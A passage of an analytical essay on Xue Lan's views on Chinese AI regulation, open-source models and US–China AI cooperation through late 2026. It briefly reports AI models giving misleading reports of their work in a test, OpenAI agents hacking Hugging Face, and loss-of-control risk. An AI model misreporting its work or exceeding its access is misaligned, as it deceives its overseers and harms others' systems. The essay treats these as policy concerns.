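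The internet regulator also became less prominent, and the final rules carried the names of bodies such as the science and industry ministries, whose work includes promoting AI. Sun and Zeng count three new articles as favourable to business. Regulators kept some independent ways to check on companies, since providers have to explain their training data and algorithms during inspections. Zou and Zhang add that academics, journalists and policy researchers, as well as companies, influence Chinese AI rules. These checks and influences offer some protection, but the cooperation Xue recommends needs a way to tell a company's expert advice from its lobbying. The profiling clause suggests that the 2023 process didn't always separate the two.

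### Content control

The revision left the rules on political content almost unchanged. Providers still have to uphold "Core Socialist Values" and prevent content that incites subversion or separatism. Whether a service needs a security assessment depends on its ability to influence public opinion or mobilise people, not on how capable the model is. An AI system that is good at breaking into computers but has little influence on public debate might therefore not need an assessment under the Interim Measures.

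Xue described these rules to Sanders as a balance between innovation and safety. He did not mention content control, which Zou and Zhang identify as a consistent focus of Chinese AI regulation. His description isn't false, because the rules also deal with discrimination, privacy and the labelling of AI-generated images. But the omission could easily lead a foreign listener to think the rules are more concerned with dangerous AI than they are.

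In March 2026 Xue told the Beijing forum that governing agents requires a move "from content security to behavioral security". An agent can delete files or spend money without writing anything forbidden, so rules designed for chatbots are a poor fit. Xue said regulators now need to watch what AI does as well as what it produces, but he did not say that China should give up controlling political content.

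Xue also told Sanders that China updates its rules from time to time. Since 2023, many of the updates have come through extra documents, including labelling guidelines and technical standards for training data and security. Zou and Zhang explain that Chinese regulators often use "interim" rules to test an approach before lawmakers write a higher-level law, but warn that the result can be a patchwork of overlapping requirements. The pacing problem may also make even detailed standards hard to enforce. In *Cybersecurity Technology*, its translation of a later national standard, the Georgetown University research centre CSET notes that enforcement of the stricter measures is uncertain because Chinese companies compete fiercely and replace their models quickly.

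### Agility and the technology crackdown

Rules that change quickly can also be hard for companies to plan around. In late 2020, regulators stopped the share offering of Ant Group, a financial technology company, 48 hours before it was due to become the world's largest. A wider crackdown on technology companies followed, peaking in 2021 and cutting their market value by more than $1 trillion. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang, interviewed for *Angela Huyue Zhang Says More*, saw few if any benefits and thought the crackdown had strengthened already dominant companies and badly damaged investors' confidence.

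Zhang had argued earlier, in the HKU Bulletin (2022), that Chinese regulation tends to "favour agility over stability". One of Zhang's examples was the start of the COVID-19 outbreak in Wuhan, where local officials largely ignored doctors' early warnings and the central government then responded quickly and forcefully. This pattern of long delay followed by sudden intervention is almost the opposite of Xue's agile governance, which is meant to start early and proceed in small steps. The crackdown is therefore better evidence of how Chinese regulators sometimes behave than of whether Xue's idea works. Still, foreign governments that want to borrow the idea have reason to ask what would keep it from turning into delay and sudden intervention.

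In April 2024 Xue said that investors in Chinese AI were short-sighted partly because they worried about changes in capital market policy, and asked for governance that was "predictable" as well as agile. A government can be both agile and predictable if it changes rules often but always publishes a draft, allows time for comments and gives notice before a rule takes effect. Regulators took all three steps with the Interim Measures.

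Even so, companies could not have predicted the result from the procedure alone. The final version appeared the same week China's premier publicly backed the big technology companies, a show of support that Pekingnology called a "boost shot". If leaders relax rules because they have become friendlier to business, companies will expect stricter rules when leaders change their minds.

### Rules as part of adoption

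In the July 2026 speech at Tsinghua, which Pekingnology published in English, Xue argued that society can't make good use of AI without rules. Xue criticised technological determinism, the view that technology follows its own path and society simply adapts, so that better models lead to social benefits more or less automatically. Xue said large-scale success with AI was still the exception in most industries, and gave two examples. Reports had suggested years earlier that AI could read medical images more accurately than doctors, but it was still unclear who would take responsibility when a life was at stake. Californian officials had told Xue that self-driving technology was ready for long-distance lorries, but they expected slow adoption because drivers' unions opposed it.

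According to Xue, AI lacks a sociotechnical system, which combines a technology with the infrastructure, institutions and habits that make it usable. Xue's main comparison is with the car, which was a toy for the rich for its first decade or two. Then Ford cut the price of the Model T from $850 to $300, governments built suitable roads, and petrol stations opened along them. Loans helped families buy cars, and insurance became available. Driving licences, traffic lights and traffic laws allowed large numbers of people to share the roads. After the Second World War, cars changed society in turn, as American families moved to the suburbs and countries came to depend on imported oil.

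Xue compares today's language models to early car engines, and computing centres, data and electricity to roads. AI also needs rules on who owns data and who pays when a system fails, as well as audits and certificates to show whether a system is safe. A good liability rule can speed up adoption, because a hospital that doesn't know who is liable for a wrong diagnosis may refuse to buy even an excellent diagnostic system.

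The lorry example is different because the unions objected to automation itself, not to a lack of rules. New institutions might reduce their opposition, for instance by supporting drivers who lose their jobs, but some rules slow a technology down because people want it slowed. The history of the car is also less reassuring about safety than about adoption. Traffic laws came after cars, and society could learn from accidents because each one did limited damage. It might not be able to learn in the same way from an AI system that escaped human control.

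Xue's argument applies less to work that a company can reorganise by itself, such as programming, because a programmer needs no licence or insurance to use AI. METR found faster progress at Anthropic, which it credited mostly to AI, and that progress did not have to wait for new public institutions. But Xue also said that AI has little effect when organisations insert it into their existing ways of working. The models' misleading reports in Epoch AI's test suggest that one reason is that people still have to check the work. Organisations that write code faster without changing how they check it may gain much less than the models' abilities would lead them to expect.

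### Open-source models

At the Beijing panel in March 2024, which Bit Wise translated, Xue said that governments and companies should encourage developers to publish open-source models, which others can download, run and modify. Xue compared current AI research to basic science, in which researchers publish their findings and get credit for being first. Companies could share their models in the same way and compete on the products they build with them. Zhang Hongjiang, a founder of the Beijing Academy of AI, agreed and added that outsiders can check an open model more easily.

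Li Hang of ByteDance gave a less idealistic explanation, saying that market leaders keep their models closed while companies in third or fourth place may open theirs to gain an advantage. The same reasoning could apply to countries. Openness had helped Chinese companies catch up, but Xue's complaint about foreign models in new shells suggests that it had also let some of them avoid doing their own research.

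The main objection to open models is that criminals and terrorists can download them too. Xue answered that people who intend to do evil will find a way whether models are open or closed, and that other useful technologies, such as biotechnology, carry the same risk. Xue thought it more important to build a system that stops people from abusing the technology.

This answer shows that closing models would not end misuse, but Xue's own point about costs suggests that opening them adds risk. If misuse is already cheap and prevention expensive, giving attackers a capable model to run privately makes misuse cheaper still. Open models would also make the system Xue wants harder to build. The Interim Measures require providers that discover illegal use to act against it, for example by warning users or suspending their service, but no provider monitors a downloaded model running on a private computer.

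Regulators also can't easily revise a decision to allow an open release, because they can't recall every copy. This matters little for a weak model, and the benefits to research may well justify publishing it. For a frontier model with dangerous abilities, agile governance would need a check before release. Zhang Hongjiang proposed at the panel that every AI model should have to pass a safety certification before release.

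## Cooperation between countries

Good national rules don't protect a country from AI models built or released abroad. Since 2024 Xue has therefore asked why governments struggle to cooperate on AI, and what the United States and China could do about it despite their rivalry.

### Many forums and little authority

In 2024 Xue said that many international bodies were working on AI, with overlapping tasks and none in charge of the others. At the Capitol Hill panel on 29 April 2026 (30 April in Beijing), Senator Sanders asked whether countries had come together against the threat from AI as they had against nuclear war and pandemics. According to Pekingnology's transcript, Xue answered that they had been trying, "but so far, not enough and not very effective". Xue gave three reasons: the risks are very uncertain, governance changes more slowly than the technology, and geopolitics makes it hard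 for the leading AI countries to design guardrails together.

Xue was more specific in the October 2026 essay for Shandong's state broadcaster, arguing that the United Nations has legitimacy but can't carry out decisions efficiently. The international AI summits can set an agenda but can't bind anyone, and companies that regulate themselves are flexible but don't answer to the public. Xue thinks a middle layer with both legitimacy and the power to act is missing.

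An example from the same essay suggests that such a body might not be enough. Xue criticises the European Union for agreeing to delay its AI Act's obligations for high-risk systems until the end of 2027, and concludes that most economies retreat when regulation threatens their competitiveness. The EU retreated even though it has legitimacy and the power to enforce its laws. If the leading AI countries don't want binding rules, a better-designed institution won't change that, so geopolitics may be the most basic of the reasons Xue gave Sanders.

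### The argument on Capitol Hill

Xue and Zeng Yi shared the panel with Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal. In the version of the exchange that the Institute for AI International Governance published, Sanders reminds Xue of an earlier lecture that called geopolitical rivalry "the big elephant in the room". Xue's case for cooperating in spite of it has two premises and a conclusion:

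1. It is inaccurate to say that the US and China are in an AI race. Many leading companies are American or Chinese today, but a disruptive invention could put companies from other countries in front. The real race is among companies everywhere, to offer the best model that is also safe.
2. If one country's AI is unsafe, every country is unsafe.
3. The two countries can therefore work together on safety standards, safety technology and protocols.

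The institute's version reads "protocols for emergencies", while the spoken transcript has only "protocols". Xue also wanted the two countries to help poorer ones gain access to AI. He called a world in which only a few countries and companies have the most powerful tools "frightening".

Xue's later statements cast doubt on whether the first premise describes the present. In the July interview that Pekingnology translated, Xue said that perhaps only China and the United States have the resources to develop the largest models. Their best models are also close in performance. In *中美AI具体谈了什么？* ("What exactly did China and the US discuss on AI?"), the blogger Wang Zhiyuan (2026) cites figures from Stanford University's AI Index for Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two answers. The top American model led the top Chinese one by 39 points, which means it would win about 55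 percent of their direct contests. Governments also act as if they were racing. In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) recalls that President Trump has said beating China is the main thing that matters in the AI race.

Xue's claim works better as advice than as a description. A government that believes it is in a race will see safety measures as lost time, so the belief is dangerous even when it is true. Describing the race as one among companies instead would remove some of the hostility between governments, but not the pressure to skip safety checks.

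The second premise has better evidence. Wang relays a CNN report that an American intelligence analyst used a chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East in spring 2026. The chatbot produced a report that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons components to Iran. Aircraft had taken off and special forces had assembled to board the ship before a senior analyst reread the report and found it baseless. CNN had four sources, the Pentagon declined to comment, and China's foreign ministry said it was unaware of the matter. If CNN's account is accurate, one country's faulty AI nearly caused a military clash with another.

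The AI risks that cross borders in this way are mainly military errors, cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. A biased hiring system, by contrast, does little harm outside the country that uses it. Even when countries agree that a danger is shared, they can disagree about who is causing it.

The conclusion is more convincing for some kinds of cooperation than for others. A technique that makes AI follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful, including to a rival's army. Sharing a detailed test of whether a model can help design a pathogen may show the other side what to look for. Emergency protocols reveal much less, because two governments can agree whom to call and what to report without disclosing how their models work.

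### The critics' reasons

Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, responded to the panel by posting that the real threat to AI safety was letting any country other than the United States set the global standard. The *Washington Post* editorial called Sanders's idea of cooperation a dangerous "fantasy", and Fox News cited critics who thought the policies Sanders supported could slow American AI development.

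The investor Marc Andreessen, another critic of the event, had set out a fuller argument in his essay *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023). He called it a category error to think that AI might decide to kill humanity, and considered Chinese dominance in AI the greatest risk. To counter that risk, he wanted the United States and its allies to develop and adopt AI as fast as they could. Someone who accepts both claims has no reason to want Xue's guardrails, since they would slow the United States and its allies to prevent something that can't happen.

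Bessent's objection is harder to answer because it could hold even if the danger is real. If China's government would use shared standards to spread its own rules or to catch up, an American lead might be safer than a joint effort. But a lead protects Americans only from other countries' AI, and some of the clearest failures of 2026 were American. After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, Bessent blamed OpenAI's management and said laboratories could slow down at any time, the Hong Kong Economic Journal reported.

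The critics have a stronger point about trust. Xue did not tell the panel how the United States could check whether Chinese laboratories were following a shared standard, or how China could check American ones. In the October essay, Xue does ask for international rules that countries can verify, and its proposals are partly an attempt to supply them.

### The October proposals

Xue's most technical proposal is mutual recognition of safety tests, under which one country would accept the results of tests done in another. Countries now use different methods and thresholds, so nobody can properly compare their verdicts on the same model. Xue says this area has the widest international agreement and manageable political sensitivity. Yet earlier in the essay, Xue describes AI safety in general as highly sensitive politically and complains that the major countries' safety institutes have divided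 into camps.

Mutual recognition would also require countries to agree on what a safety test is for. Singer and colleagues found that China's security assessments for generative AI are mainly about political content, so American regulators would have no reason to recognise them. The proposal could work for a narrow set of tests, such as tests of whether a model helps people make a nerve agent, if both countries kept political content out of them.

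A second proposal is for China and the United States to notify each other of the risks they find in frontier models. Xue expected this to be the priority in the first round of their official dialogue, because it is technical and could build basic trust. Notification is more demanding than an emergency line. A government can report an accident without saying much about its best models, but a warning about risks may reveal abilities of an unreleased model that the government most wants to keep secret from its rival.

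Xue would divide the remaining work among three kinds of institution:

- The UN would be the main channel, concentrating on tasks such as helping countries to build up their AI skills and resources.
- The International Organization for Standardization and national research institutes would handle technical standards and the recognition of tests.
- Major powers would settle the most sensitive questions between themselves or in small groups.

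Xue warns that this division would only add to the fragmentation unless countries decide how the layers connect, for instance how a deal between major powers becomes a rule for everyone. The essay leaves this hard question open. Xue also complains that developing countries are largely absent from AI governance, but this plan would exclude them from the first decisions on the most dangerous matters.

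Xue also wants working groups on three dangers: AI that helps to design chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, AI attacks on critical infrastructure, and loss of control. Xue assigns these to the new organisation that China has founded, although they are among the most sensitive questions, which the division of labour would seem to give to the major powers.

### WAICO and CnAISDA

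That organisation is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which began in Shanghai in July 2026 with 29 member states. Eight more had joined by the time of the October essay. In the July interview, Xue called it "a complete misconception" that WAICO might replace the UN in some areas. He said the UN's 193 members give it legitimacy and the power to bring countries together, and that a country that ignores its decisions faces moral condemnation. In his view, WAICO would complement the UN by turning ideas into action.

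WAICO has 37 members, fewer than a fifth as many as the UN, and most of its founders are developing countries. This gives some under-represented countries a voice, but it doesn't make WAICO the body with both legitimacy and power that Xue is looking for. If members recognized each other's safety tests, it would achieve little unless the United States accepted the results too, because most members don't build frontier models. Xue describes WAICO only as an important step and advises it to earn trust gradually through practical work.

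That work would include large-scale training in using open-source models, where Xue says Chinese models have an advantage in downloads. Xue accuses some countries, without naming them, of promoting their own technology in the name of empowerment while making others dependent on it. Xue acknowledged in July that Chinese companies would also gain from China's offer, because they could install AI systems and build infrastructure abroad. Open models leave their users freer, but data centres and maintenance contracts from a single country could still make them dependent.

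In February 2025, before WAICO, Xue helped launch the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) in Paris, around the time of the AI summit there. Britain, the United States and several other countries already had national AI safety institutes and had formed an international network without China. CnAISDA, which includes Tsinghua, gave those institutes a Chinese counterpart.

Twenty months later, Xue still complained in the October essay that the international network was not inclusive and that India was preparing a separate safety network for developing countries. CnAISDA had made contact easier, but by Xue's account the safety institutes remained divided.

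### Different tones for different audiences

In Washington Xue blamed "the geopolitical situation" for the lack of cooperation and did not criticise any country. Xue was much more critical in the October essay, writing that leading technological countries treat winning the AI competition as a way to protect their "technological hegemony and so-called national security", and use export controls and exclusive alliances to that end. Xue argues that these countries are presenting a technology blockade as governance, which goes beyond a difference of position.

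The charge of disguise is only partly fair, because American officials often say openly that they restrict chips to stay ahead. In November, Bessent argued that American laboratories had to keep their lead because this was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). His comment after the panel fits Xue's description better, because it made American control of the global standard a condition of safety.

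Events may explain some of the change in tone. Wang notes that on 8 September three American agencies had accused six Chinese companies of distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. But the essay is close to the official line, so it is weak evidence of what Xue privately thinks of Washington. A foreign ministry spokesperson objected to "closed and exclusive small circles" when asked in November about an AI supply-chain agreement between the United States and nine other countries, the China News Service reported.

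Xue's practical aims changed much less. The October essay still describes agreement between the United States and China as a foundation for global rules, and calls for governments to protect scientific cooperation from geopolitics. Xue was less hopeful in the July interview, telling a Chinese reporter there was then "little reason to expect more" from the United States on global AI governance.

The essay also overstates an American warning. Xue writes that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had recently called on frontier companies to "pause" their technical progress. Amodei had called for a slowdown in September. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei's follow-up essay, opposes a general pause. It proposes letting governments block particular training runs that are too risky, and having companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model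 to help build the next one. Xue could not have read the follow-up when writing, but "pause" was already too strong a word for what Amodei had requested. The stronger word helps Xue's argument that the world needs the safety measures China is offering.

### What US–China talks had produced by December 2026

Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing in May 2026 that their governments should discuss AI. Officials held the first session in New York on 20 September, during a day of trade negotiations. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes China's commerce ministry calling it the first AI dialogue under the trade mechanism. The two governments had already held separate AI talks in Geneva in 2024, under Joe Biden. Bessent, who led the American side, hoped the two countries would agree on the main risks, and named runaway agents and attackers who don't work for any state.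 His position was close to Xue's second premise, though he had dismissed Sanders's panel five months earlier.

Xi then visited Washington, and on 26 September the Chinese government confirmed what the White House had announced overnight. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), from the news site ChinaTechNews, prints both governments' statements. Both governments promise a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with another session in November, and a communication channel for AI incidents. The American statement calls AI "super intelligence" throughout, which is Trump's preferred name for it and doesn't limit the talks to systems more capable than people.

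The channel resembles the emergency protocols in the institute's version of Xue's panel remarks. It is narrower than Xue's proposal for giving notice of risks, because it covers incidents but not what a new model might do. The October essay doesn't mention the September agreement and describes the first round of dialogue as still to come, so Xue probably finished writing the essay before the agreement.

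Wang suggests that the near-boarding of the cargo ship led to the channel, on the grounds that CNN published the story two days before the New York talks. The dates are weak evidence, because the two governments had reportedly been planning talks for mid-September well before then. Wang makes a more useful point that the negotiators did not settle who decides whether an incident is a serious threat to national security, or whether one side can set the threshold alone. The agreement also does not address chip export controls, the main economic dispute, because the American trade representative had kept them off the agenda.

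At a press conference two days after the announcement, a journalist asked whether China had moved towards the American preference for a limited arrangement about safety and warnings. According to the Russian news agency Sputnik, the spokesperson replied that the UN should remain the main channel, but that China was also willing to talk through the bilateral dialogue. This is close to Xue's division of labour, in which the UN has a broad role and the major powers discuss sensitive questions directly.

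Bessent expected the next round to go further. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that on 10 November he hoped to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before their release. That would be a first step towards Xue's idea of recognising each other's tests, though sharing testing methods is much easier than accepting a rival's test results. Bessent still described the incident channel as something the two sides had agreed to establish.

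The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres.

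After the meeting Bessent announced that Trump and Xi had agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation unless a human is involved in the decision. This would be broader than the agreement Xi made with Biden in November 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But the account by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), includes only Xi's general call for human control, not a military pledge. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) pointed out that neither side had explained how the pledge would work. Involvement could mean that an officer examines the evidence, as the senior analyst did with the cargo ship, or merely that someone approves what the machine recommends.

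By early December, the US and Chinese governments had held one session on AI and agreed to hold another. They had also agreed to set up a channel, but had not publicly defined its use. They had not announced any shared safety standard, any recognition of each other's tests or any duty to report a dangerous model before an accident. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.
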